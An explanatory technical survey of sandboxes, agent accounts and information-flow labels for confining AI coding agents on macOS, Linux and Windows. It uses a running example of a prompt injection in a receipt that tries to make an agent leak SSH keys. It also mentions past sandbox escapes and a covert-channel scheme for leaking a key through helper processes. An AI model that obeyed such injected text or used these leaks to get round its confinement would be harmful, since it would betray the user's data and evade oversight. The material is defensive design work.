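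A trusted program of this kind can follow fixed rules in a browser, because the browser's developers know which requests a web page should cause. For Alice's agent, it would have to decide whether the agent needs the bank statement for the job or is following an instruction hidden in a receipt. The request to open the file would look the same in both cases. Asking Alice each time would leave the decision to her, but as with phone permissions, she might soon approve requests without reading them.

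## Coding agents inside Linux and macOS sandboxes

At first, coding agents relied on users to approve each risky step. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Users approved about 93% of these requests and within weeks were paying less attention to them.

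Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers still know little about whether developers who check an agent's code closely also check its actions closely.

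Even a user who reads carefully can't tell from a request to run "python3 setup.py" what the script will do. Some agent runtimes filter commands by their text, which has the same weakness. A filter that blocks the delete command rm doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Such filters failed in 52 of the reports, and the user had switched on automatic approval in 80. The reports show how these failures happen but not how often, because they cover only failures that someone noticed and made public.

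A sandbox limits what a command can affect, no matter how the command is written. The user accepts the boundary once, and the agent then works inside it mostly without asking. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures convenience, while safety depends on what the agent can still access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this approach works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

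### The defaults in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs its commands in a sandbox by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and any program that a command starts, such as Git or a test runner, inherits the same limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The agent runtime itself stays outside and runs with the user's full permissions. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives a reason for each default:

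| Access | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Almost anything the user can read | Compilers and other tools need libraries and settings from outside the project |
| Write files | Only in the workspace, the folder the agent is working on | The agent can edit code without asking about every change |
| Write to .git and .codex inside the workspace | No | The agent can't change its own settings or the scripts that Git runs automatically |
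| Use the network | No | A command can't upload what it has read |

The sandbox protects the .git folder because the agent could otherwise plant a script there, and Git would run it outside the sandbox the next time Alice used Git herself. Other code in the workspace can create the same problem. OpenAI warns that an agent could alter a software package installed there, which Alice's editor might then run with her full permissions.

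OpenAI also acknowledges that broad read access may leave sensitive files elsewhere on the disk readable, such as settings files that contain access keys. It accepts this because limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows. Alice's SSH keys are therefore safe only as long as nothing can send them off her computer. The network block stops a command from sending them directly, but the runtime passes the command's output to a model on a remote server. If a misled agent prints a key, the key leaves Alice's computer as part of the conversation.

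Suppose Alice starts Codex with ~/Reports as its workspace. The agent can read the receipts and write the summary, but it can't send the mail, so it asks to run the mail command outside the sandbox. Alice told the agent to send the report, so she expects this request and will probably approve it. If a hidden instruction has changed what the command sends, she would have to read the command closely to notice.

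She can do better with a custom permission profile that makes ~/.ssh unreadable and allows connections to a named mail server, but she has to know that she needs one. Many coding agents offer a ready-made alternative, which is to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers of this kind lead users to turn the sandbox off altogether, so the fatigue that sandboxes were meant to prevent can return.

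### Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime and NVIDIA's OpenShell

Claude Code's sandbox is built on Sandbox Runtime, an open-source package that uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Anthropic released the package as a research preview so that developers can confine other programs, including whole agents and MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common protocol.

In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user enables it, and it covers only shell commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. If Alice makes ~/.ssh unreadable only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't open her keys, but that setting doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool. Local MCP servers run with her full access. To protect the keys, she has to restrict shell commands, the Read tool and the MCP servers separately.

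Sandboxed commands cannot connect directly to the network. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a program on Alice's machine that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty. This control is finer than the port rules of SELinux and Landlock because it can allow one web server and refuse the rest. Anthropic came to regard permitting a domain as allowing everything the site can do. If a permitted site accepts uploads, the agent can upload to it.

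OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for fleets of agents, puts the whole agent in the sandbox and is stricter by default. It uses Landlock to restrict the agent to folders named in a policy file. According to NVIDIA, the default policy leaves out the places where credentials are usually stored. Each sandbox can have its own policy (NVIDIA, *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent*, 2026), so Alice's receipts agent and her photographs agent can have different permissions.

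| | Codex | Claude Code | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Commands and Codex's own file operations | Shell commands | The whole agent |
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| SSH keys readable by default | Usually | Yes | No |
| Network by default | None | Only through a proxy | Only what the policy permits |

The stricter default suits an agent with a prepared environment. On a developer's laptop, it would cause the same difficulty that led OpenAI to allow broad reads. OpenShell fixes its file rules when it creates the sandbox, so an agent that discovers partway through a task that it needs ~/Bank must start again in a new sandbox. The network rules can change while the agent runs (NVIDIA calls them "hot-reloadable"), so Alice could withdraw access to the mail server once the report was sent, which Landlock alone doesn't let her do.

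OpenShell enforces its policy outside the agent's process, and NVIDIA argues that the model's output can't influence it there. Sandboxes can fail when part of the enforcement code is inside the boundary it guards. IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* identifies this weakness in two Codex flaws that OpenAI has since fixed.

A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. GitLab, a platform for developing software, uses Sandbox Runtime for agents that run on its build machines. If a machine lacks the permissions that the sandbox needs, the agent runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab has added a setting that makes the job fail instead, but an administrator has to turn it on.

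### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code mostly enforce rules written before a command starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that some decisions have to be made while the command is running. For example, installing a package needs the network, but running its tests afterwards usually doesn't. A fixed rule for the whole job would either block the installation or give the tests network access too.

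Sandlock is a Linux sandbox that runs without administrator rights. It has the kernel enforce every rule that can be settled in advance, using Landlock for rules on folders and TCP ports and a seccomp filter to block dangerous system calls. A supervisor, which is an ordinary program outside the sandbox, makes the decisions that depend on values known only at run time, such as the address a program tries to connect to, the arguments it passes to a new program, and the page it requests from a web server.

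The supervisor relies on a seccomp feature called user notification. When a sandboxed program makes one of the selected system calls, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor, which can refuse the call, let it continue or carry it out itself. Sandlock starts a program in this order:

1. It creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself.
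2. The child waits until the supervisor is ready to receive notifications.
3. The child then executes the agent's command, so none of the untrusted code runs unsupervised.

If the kernel is too old for the Landlock features that Sandlock needs, Sandlock refuses to start, which is the opposite of GitLab's default.

### The race between checking and using an argument

Unlike a seccomp filter, a supervisor can read the program's memory and find the address or file name there. This can reopen the gap between check and access that some older tools left. Suppose Alice's policy allows connections only to her mail server:

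1. A program asks to connect, and the address in its memory is the mail server's.
2. The supervisor reads the address, finds it on the list and tells the kernel to continue.
3. Another thread of the same program replaces the address in memory.
4. The kernel reads the memory again and connects to the new address.

Sandlock avoids this race in three ways, depending on the call.

For network connections, the supervisor copies the address once and checks the copy. It then obtains a duplicate of the program's socket, the kernel's handle for the connection, and connects the duplicate to the copied address. The original call never continues, so the kernel does not need to read the program's memory again, and changing the address there after the check does not affect the connection.

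The supervisor can't do the same for the call that starts another program, because that call has to replace the code of the process that makes it. Instead, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could write to that process's memory, reads the arguments, and then lets the call continue. It also tracks newly created processes so that it doesn't miss any. If it can't freeze all of these threads and processes, it refuses the call.

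For file names, Sandlock leaves the decision to Landlock, which checks the file that the kernel has actually found.

A developer can attach a function to the supervisor to tighten the policy as the job proceeds, for instance by cutting off network access when the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn against treating the program's name as a security boundary. A hostile program can call itself anything, so the name is useful only as a signal to tighten the rules that the kernel enforces.

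Sandlock can also hold back changes to files until the job ends and then apply or discard them. Alice could look at the report before it reached ~/Reports. Sandlock can't hold back network traffic this way.

### Alice's report in two stages

Prompt injection is most dangerous when one program has private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages out. Alice's agent needs all three. Sandlock lets a developer split such a job into a pipeline, a series of programs that each run in their own sandbox and pass their output to the next. In Wang and Zheng's example, one program reads a private file, and the next converts the text to capitals but has no permission to open the file.

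For Alice's job, the stages could be:

| | Stage 1: read the receipts | Stage 2: write and send the report |
|---|---|---|
| May read | ~/Receipts and system libraries | System libraries |
| May write | Only to the pipe | ~/Reports |
| May connect to | Nothing | The mail server |
| Receives text from strangers | Yes | Only what stage 1 passes on |

Suppose a receipt contains a hidden instruction to send the keys in ~/.ssh to a web address. Neither stage can open the keys. Stage 1 also has no network access, and Stage 2 can connect only to the mail server, so the theft fails even if both programs follow the instruction.

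The receipts themselves are less secure, because Sandlock controls what each stage may do but doesn't inspect what passes through the pipe, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge. Stage 1 could pass on the full text of the receipts along with an instruction to mail it to a stranger. As with SELinux, the network rule doesn't restrict who receives the mail. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method, host and path, but these rules don't cover the body of the request, where a mail service reached over the web would normally receive the recipient's address.

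The design is much stronger if stage 2 is an ordinary program that has the accountant's address written into it and accepts only dates, categories and amounts. This resembles Lampson's proposal to restrict the form of a bill. A false receipt could still distort the totals, but it couldn't change where they were sent.

Where the language model runs also matters. If ordinary software can extract the figures, stage 1 needs no model, but irregular or badly scanned receipts may require one. A model on Alice's own computer would keep stage 1 offline, while a remote model would need a connection to its server, which would again combine the private data, the hostile text and an outside connection in one stage. Alice also cannot let the model choose the stages' rights after it has read the receipts, because the hostile text could mislead it into choosing broader ones. Wang and Zheng leave the developer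 to decide how to divide the task soundly.

### What Sandlock costs

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They compared it with an unconfined program and with the container system Docker in its ordinary configuration with root privileges. They measured start-up time as the median of 20 runs of a command that prints a line of text. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took about 44 times as long. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a user would notice Docker's delay if each command had its own container.

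The throughput test used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and took the median of five runs. A separate test sent a 256-byte message back and forth under rules that made the supervisor handle every message.

| Test | Unconfined | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 24% fewer than unconfined |
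| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 24% fewer than unconfined |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Message round trip through the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no supervisor) |

The Redis result is good, but it applies to fixed rules, under which the kernel decides almost everything alone. The last row shows that run-time decisions add 35 microseconds. This makes no difference to an agent that waits a second or more for its model, but it would slow a program that exchanges many small messages.

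The researchers also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock blocked forbidden actions, such as reading a folder outside the policy, and it passed all ten. The checks used simple requests, not attempts by an attacker to break out. Python, Node and two other common tools worked without changes once they had access to their temporary folders.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container isolates a program with namespaces and a file system of its own, but it shares the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times, although they describe a test set-up only for Sandlock and Docker:

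| System | What separates the program from the host | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Rules in the host's kernel and a supervisor | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or Firejail | Namespaces and seccomp in the host's kernel | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | Namespaces and a separate file-system image | 300 ms |

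With Sandlock or Docker, a program that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel can reach everything on the machine. A program in a microVM would first have to break out of the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng therefore recommend microVMs for hostile code from many customers on shared servers.

OpenAI chose not to use containers or virtual machines for the Codex sandbox because developers customize their laptops, and reproducing that environment elsewhere takes work. Anthropic chose a virtual machine to run code for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose users often can't judge a shell command. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has selected, and the user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Alice's would contain a read-only ~/Receipts and a writable ~/Reports, but no ~/.ssh.

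When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent runtime outside it and kept only the code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

Developers can combine the two approaches. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that leave Claude Code or Codex on the user's machine but run every command in a separate Linux environment. One uses Apple's containers, another uses an emulated computer, and a third uses WebAssembly, a portable format for running code in isolation. In all three, commands can reach only the folders and hosts the user allows.

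None of these sandboxes controls how an agent uses what it can reach inside them. Amazon's Strands Box, a sandbox for Macs, tries to do so with rules that depend on what the agent has already done. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it uses Seatbelt to force commands, Python code and network traffic through checkpoints that share one history. A rule can block web requests after the agent has read from a certain folder, or allow only three chat messages in ten minutes. A similar rule could limit Alice's agent to a single email. However, the history leaves out files to which the user has granted direct access. The checkpoints also add a lot of complex code, and a bug in it could let the agent bypass the rules.

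### Still Alice's process

All Linux and macOS sandboxes that run on Alice's own system without a virtual machine share a limitation with Landlock. The sandboxed process normally keeps her user ID, so the kernel has no record that an agent is acting for her. Files the agent writes belong to Alice, like those she writes herself. If the sandbox lets the agent contact another program on the machine, such as the ssh-agent that holds her keys, that program receives a request from Alice's user ID and has no standard way to detect that a restricted agent sent it.

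Anthropic lists as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions. The company suspects that the answer is a mixture. OpenAI had to settle part of this question on Windows, where firewall rules for a user applied equally to the user and to the commands her agent ran. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that OpenAI had to run the agent's commands under separate accounts to block only those commands.

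## Giving agents their own operating-system identity

OpenAI at first tried to avoid separate accounts on Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without approval. The team wanted the same defaults as on macOS and Linux, where Codex could read almost anything but could write only in its workspace and could not use the network.

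### Three Windows tools that did not fit

The team first considered three mechanisms that Windows already had, as Wiesen explains.

AppContainer limits an application to the resources it declares, and the operating system enforces that limit. It suits applications whose developers know in advance which resources the application will need, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model chooses.

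Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It can run almost any software and isolates it well. But Codex has to work on the user's real project with the tools already installed on the computer, and Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files, looked simpler but couldn't give write access to Codex alone. If Codex ran at low integrity and gave its workspace a low label, Windows would block its writes everywhere else. But every other low-integrity process on the computer could also write to the user's project, including a browser process that an attacker had taken over.

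### Two checks on every write

OpenAI needed a permission that applied only to Codex's commands. Windows ties permissions to security identifiers, or SIDs. Each user, group and login session has one, and a program can also create a synthetic SID that doesn't belong to any real account.

OpenAI's prototype created a synthetic SID called sandbox-write. It added this SID to the access lists of the workspace and any other folders the user had made writable. It also denied the SID write access to the .git, .codex and .agents subfolders, which hold settings and scripts that the agent should not change.

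Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token, a kind of access token with which every write must pass two checks:

1. The user must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one SID on a separate list in the token must have permission too.

The list contained sandbox-write, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone, the group that includes all users. If Alice started Codex with her Reports folder as the workspace, the checks would give these results:

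| Request | Alice | SIDs on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the summary to Reports | yes | yes | allowed |
| Change .codex inside Reports | yes | no | denied |
| Change a receipt | yes | no | denied |
| Read the SSH keys | yes | no check | allowed |

For writes, this comes close to the compound principals in Taos, because the token identifies both Alice and the sandbox, and Windows takes both into account. One gap is that the agent can still change any file that both Alice and Everyone may change.

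The prototype needed no administrator rights, but updating the access lists of a large workspace could be slow. Changing the rules later meant updating the lists again, whereas on macOS Codex can just generate a new Seatbelt profile.

### The firewall could not use the second identity

Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights to add a rule, so the prototype tried to block network access by changing the settings that programs read when they start. It directed web traffic to a dead address on the same computer, made Git's SSH connections fail, and placed dummy versions of the ssh and scp commands ahead of the real ones.

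This stopped many common tools. But a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself, as some harmless programs do and any competent attacker would. Wiesen therefore describes the limits as advisory.

Even with administrator rights, OpenAI could not write a firewall rule that covered Codex's commands and nothing else:

| What the rule would match | Problem |
|---|---|
| The sandbox-write SID | The firewall can't match SIDs on a token's restricted list |
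| Alice's account | The rule also blocks Alice's other programs |
| codex.exe | The rule misses Git, Python and other programs that Codex starts |
| python.exe | The rule blocks all Python programs, including Alice's own |
| A port, such as 443 for the web | The rule affects other programs and leaves other ports open |

The file system could check Alice's identity together with the sandbox's, but the firewall could check only the account. OpenAI therefore dropped its goal of avoiding administrator rights and created two local accounts. CodexSandboxOffline runs commands that must not use the network, and a firewall rule blocks all its outgoing traffic. CodexSandboxOnline has no such rule. Both accounts still use write-restricted tokens.

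The set-up program encrypts the passwords of both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them. Otherwise a misled agent in the offline account might be able to log in to the online one.

Starting a command also became more complicated. Codex itself runs as Alice, and Windows would not reliably let it start a program with a restricted token for a different account. Codex now starts a small helper program under the sandbox account. The helper creates a restricted version of its own token and uses it to run the command.

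The new accounts also kept the agent from reading many of Alice's files, because by default Windows does not let one user read another's profile folder. This could have protected her SSH keys. But OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever its user could, so the set-up program gives the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile and several system folders.

The change also removed Alice from the token. In the prototype, each command ran as Alice with an extra SID for the sandbox. In the current version, the account, the login session and the synthetic SID all belong to the sandbox. An administrator can tell that Codex ran a command, but the token doesn't show that Codex was acting for Alice.

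### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft also chose separate accounts, which *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that uses applications by clicking and typing. The agent runs under a standard account, without administrator rights. Users can share folders with this account as they would with another person who uses the computer, and can withdraw access at any time.

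The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The first preview gave agents read and write access to six folders when they needed it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A later preview let users choose for each agent whether to allow this access always, never or only after a prompt.

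That setting covers all six folders together. If Alice keeps her receipts and medical letters in Documents, she can't use the setting to give the agent only the receipts or to make them read-only. She would do better to keep the receipts in a folder outside the six and share that folder with the agent's account through an ordinary access list.

Microsoft's principles for these agents also state that their permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound" and should never exceed those of the user who started them. Giving an agent its own account does not guarantee that its permissions will expire or stay within the user's. The folder settings have no end date, and Windows checks the agent's permissions separately from Alice's. If an administrator shared a payroll folder with the agent's account but not with Alice, the agent could read it and tell her what it contained.

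Windows treats an agent account as another user, as a bug in the preview showed. When users tried to shut down the computer while Copilot was working, Windows could warn them that someone else was still using it.

### Process and session containers

In June 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers describe an agent's limits in one format and choose how strongly to isolate the agent. MXC became generally available on 7 October, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reported.

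The two main types of container differ in whose account the agent uses:

| | Process container | Session container |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user's, with extra restrictions | A separate account for the agent |
| Desktop and clipboard | The user's, if the policy allows it | Separate from the user's |
| Main use | Commands and code that the model writes | Long tasks and work in applications |
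| Systems | Windows, macOS and Linux | Windows |

MXC's process containers use AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its session containers provide more separation and, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), protect against an agent that imitates the user's windows or sends false keystrokes. Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent's identity, which can be local to the computer or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. MXC can also use Linux containers on Windows and, experimentally, microVMs.

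Codex was among the products that supported MXC at its general release, even though OpenAI had earlier rejected AppContainer. MXC makes it easier to find out what an open-ended agent needs. Its development kit can collect the locations of installed tools for the policy. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a "learning" mode that blocks and records forbidden requests, and a "permissive" mode that only records them. These records are available only for process containers on Windows. Like the logs from SELinux's permissive mode, they are most useful for repeated jobs.

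### What the policy states and who can change it

An MXC policy is a set of JSON data, a common text format for settings. In the preview, it could list folders to read, folders to read and write, network permissions, access to the clipboard and display, and a time limit. A shortened policy for Alice's job might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths":  ["C:\\Users\\Alice\\Receipts"],
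    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Users\\Alice\\Reports"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": true },
  "timeoutMs": 14400000
}
```

The four-hour time limit would end the job this evening. The SSH keys are not on either list. The network setting is much too broad, because the agent needs to reach only its model and the mail server. The preview could not filter network traffic by host on Windows. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), which announced the general release, states that policies can specify network destinations. Such a policy would block an unknown web server, but it would not limit the agent to emailing one recipient.

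Microsoft warned on the preview's code page that some policies allowed too much and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It planned to correct those policies before general release.

Developers and IT administrators write the policy, and the agent can't change it from inside the container. How much this protects depends on whether the developer puts the whole agent in the MXC container or only the code that the model generates. If the runtime stays outside and creates a policy for each command, it must not let a model that has read hostile text choose which folders the command can access.

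Administrators will also be able to add their own restrictions through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, whatever the developer has allowed. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that these controls were not ready for the October release. On 20 November, Nair (2026) wrote in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that Microsoft was introducing them. Alice has no IT department, so on her own computer she depends on the settings the agent's developer offers.

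### What a separate account loses

If an agent has its own account, logs record its actions separately from Alice's. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends a distinct identity for every agent for this reason. The separate account also lets Alice withdraw the agent's permissions without changing her own.

But the 2026 essay *Delegation as an OS Primitive* objects that a service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so it no longer shows whom the program is acting for. If Alice and Bob share an agent, the log doesn't show which of them asked for the work. Giving the agent a separate account for each of them would help, but someone would have to record which account was for whom. The accounts still wouldn't show whether the agent was preparing a report or sorting photographs.

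An agent's account can also accumulate permissions. In its documentation for agents in Teams, Outlook and other office products, Microsoft distinguishes access on a user's behalf, which lasts for a single request, from an agent's own access, which persists and accumulates. The same can happen with folders on a personal computer. If Alice shares her receipts with the agent today and her photographs tomorrow, its account can open both folders until she removes a permission.

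Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent working for one person use its own identity and attach that person's identity to every request. The agent could then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs would name both. Thakker would let an agent use its own identity alone when it works for a whole business, such as by sorting support tickets from all its customers.

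This rule would have kept Alice from learning the contents of the payroll folder. OpenAI's prototype applied the same rule to file writes. But two names do not fully describe Alice's delegation. The system would also need a record that the permission covers the receipts, the reports folder and one message to the accountant, and that it ends this evening. If a single credential held all of this, and the agent could not alter it, the file system and the mail service could check the same grant. The accounts that OpenAI and Microsoft create do not contain this information.

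Microsoft has begun to address attribution. According to its *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, developers can give IT and security teams a better view of what a coding agent did, which tools it used and which resources it accessed. At the October release, Microsoft wrote that Entra would "soon" help distinguish agents' activity from users'. This would make logs clearer, but it would restrict an agent only if Windows also used the distinction when deciding whether to grant access.

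### AgentKernel: identity in a layer above the kernel

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new layer for identity and delegation. The paper points out that when an agent gives a sub-agent too much authority, an ordinary kernel registers only normal communication between two processes. The kernel manages files and network connections but has no record of the delegation behind a request.

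AgentKernel sits between agents and the operating system, and does not replace the Linux or Windows kernel. Agents must go through it to access models, tools and stored data. A remote registry enrols agents and gives them credentials. A component on the computer, called the agent kernel, enforces the rules.

An agent's identity is meant to establish who built it, what code it runs and who authorised it to run. Taos similarly checked a program's code before giving it a role. In AgentKernel, agents also verify each other before handing over work, and a chain of capabilities is meant to show where the authority came from. Alice's PDF parser could therefore check that its task came from an agent she had authorised.

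This would stop a stranger's program from pretending to be Alice's agent, but it would not by itself stop her real agent from following a hidden instruction in a receipt, because the agent's credentials would still be valid. Other parts of the design are meant to address this by labelling untrusted text before it reaches the model and keeping the labels on anything the agent stores in memory.

The ordinary kernel still controls files and processes. AgentKernel uses eBPF programs to monitor the processes that a tool starts and compare their system calls with the tool's permissions. But if a process escaped this monitoring, the permissions of its ordinary user account would again determine what it could access.

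Zou and colleagues support their proposal with a security analysis and a comparison with existing systems, so the proposal's scores below are based on what the design is supposed to do. The scores for the Windows systems are based on what they can enforce if someone configures them for Alice's job.

| Test | Codex on Windows | Agent workspace | MXC | AgentKernel design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent and user recorded | Codex only | Agent only | Process container: Alice and the container; session container: agent only | Both |
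| 2. A subset of authority | Partly: limits on writing and the network, but broad reading | Partly: by folder | Mostly: by folder and network destination | Yes, for each tool |
| 3. Expiry and revocation | No end date | Alice can revoke access, but there is no end date | A time limit for each run | The registry could withdraw credentials |
| 4. Less authority for a sub-agent | No | Only with another account | Only with another container | Yes |
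| 5. Restrictions on data after reading | No | No | No | Partly: labels on stored data |
| 6. Limits the agent can't change | Yes, for its commands | Yes | Yes, for everything inside the container | Yes |

On the fourth test, Windows could give Alice's PDF parser a separate account or container with access only to the receipts. According to Microsoft, a contained tool server already runs in its own session under a separate agent account. But separating two programs does not guarantee that one has less authority than the other. The parser's account could have access to a folder that the main agent can't open, and the agent could then use the parser to read it.

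## Kernel monitors that follow data after it is read

Most sandboxes and agent accounts control file access and network access separately. They can stop Alice's PDF parser from reading her receipts or from using the network, but they can't make one depend on the other. Alice may want to let the parser fetch an exchange rate from the web, but stop it from sending anything out once it has read a receipt. Amazon's Strands Box supports such rules, but only for actions that pass through its checkpoints.

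Even if the parser's own connections were blocked, another program could pass the data on, as in Lampson's confinement problem. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* gives the example of a virus scanner taken over by an attacker. On Linux, the scanner could leave the user's data in a temporary file for its update program, which needs network access, to send out. A restriction on the data therefore has to follow the data from one program to the next.

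### Labels that any program can create

Bell and LaPadula's labels follow data after it is read, but only a central authority can create a label or remove one from data. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that let any program do both for its own data, an approach called decentralised information-flow control.

In Asbestos, an experimental operating system from 2005, a program could create a "compartment" for its data. It then held the right to release data from that compartment and could pass the right on like a capability. When a process received a message, the kernel added the sender's labels to the receiver's. A web server would soon have collected all its users' labels and been unable to reply to any of them. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, by Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, solved this with "event processes", which keep each user's data apart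 inside a single process. The paper's web server needed about 1.5 pages of memory per user.

HiStar, which followed a year later, restricts what the virus scanner can do with the user's files. The files have a secrecy label, which the scanner must take on before it can read them. After that, it can't pass anything to the network or to the update program. A 110-line program called wrap has the right to remove the label and shows the scanner's result to the user. The user has to trust wrap and the kernel, but not the scanner, which has more than 40,000 lines of code.

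Asbestos changed a receiver's labels automatically, while in HiStar a process has to request the change. An automatic change can itself carry information. Suppose a misled program has read Alice's SSH keys, and an unlabelled helper contacts the attacker's server every second. To send a 1, the program writes to the helper, which picks up the label and can no longer contact the server. To send a 0, it does nothing. With enough helpers, it could send a whole key. In HiStar, the helper would have to take on the label before it could receive the message, so its silence would reveal nothing about the key. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, argue that systems like Asbestos are inherently open to covert channels.

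### Flume's rule for sending

Flume brought these ideas to Linux and OpenBSD. As Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, describe it, a label is a set of tags, each standing for one kind of secret. Let S(p) be the secrecy label of process p, meaning the tags of all the secret data it may have seen. For processes without special rights, the rule is the same as Bell and LaPadula's:

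- p may send to q only if S(p) ⊆ S(q).

Flume treats a file as a process with a fixed label and the network as a process whose label is always empty.

Each tag comes with two capabilities. One lets a process add the tag to its label, and the other lets it remove the tag. Let D(p) be the set of tags for which p holds both. The full rule for secrecy is:

- p may send to q only if S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q).

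Suppose the tag r marks Alice's receipts. She could let every program add r but allow only a small mail program to remove it. Once the parser has read a receipt, its label is {r}, and the checks are:

| Sender | Receiver | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Temporary file labelled {r} | {r} ⊆ {r} | allowed |
| Parser | Network | {r} ⊆ { } | denied |
| Parser | Mail program | {r} ⊆ { } ∪ {r} | allowed |
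| Mail program | Network | { } ⊆ { } | allowed |

Releasing data from a label is called declassification, and Alice's report can't be sent without it. The mail program can check that the recipient is the accountant. Flume requires such a program to mark the connections it uses for declassification, so it doesn't accidentally release data through others.

Choosing what to release is harder. According to the HiStar paper, even one bit of the scanner's output, such as whether any file is infected, would be hard to publish safely, because a compromised scanner could use that bit to encode anything in the user's files. Alice's mail program has the same problem with a summary written by a misled agent.

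To test Flume on real software, Krohn and colleagues adapted MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of code. They changed about 1,000 lines and moved the access rules into a separate module, also about 1,000 lines long. The new version closed at least three security holes in the original. It was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at writing them, mainly because Flume's monitor ran outside the kernel and handled many system calls for the wiki.

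### Attaching labels with eBPF

Linux can now do much of this tracking with eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel. The kernel accepts a program only after verifying that it will finish and access memory only in permitted ways. The program runs whenever the kernel reaches a chosen hook. At a security hook, it can refuse an operation before it happens. It can also store a label with a process or an inode, the kernel's record of a file, which stays the same when the file is renamed.

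Agent-Warden uses eBPF to record where an agent's data goes, without blocking anything. A child process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks the files it writes, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked too. When a marked child exits, its parent also receives the mark, even if it never used the child's output.

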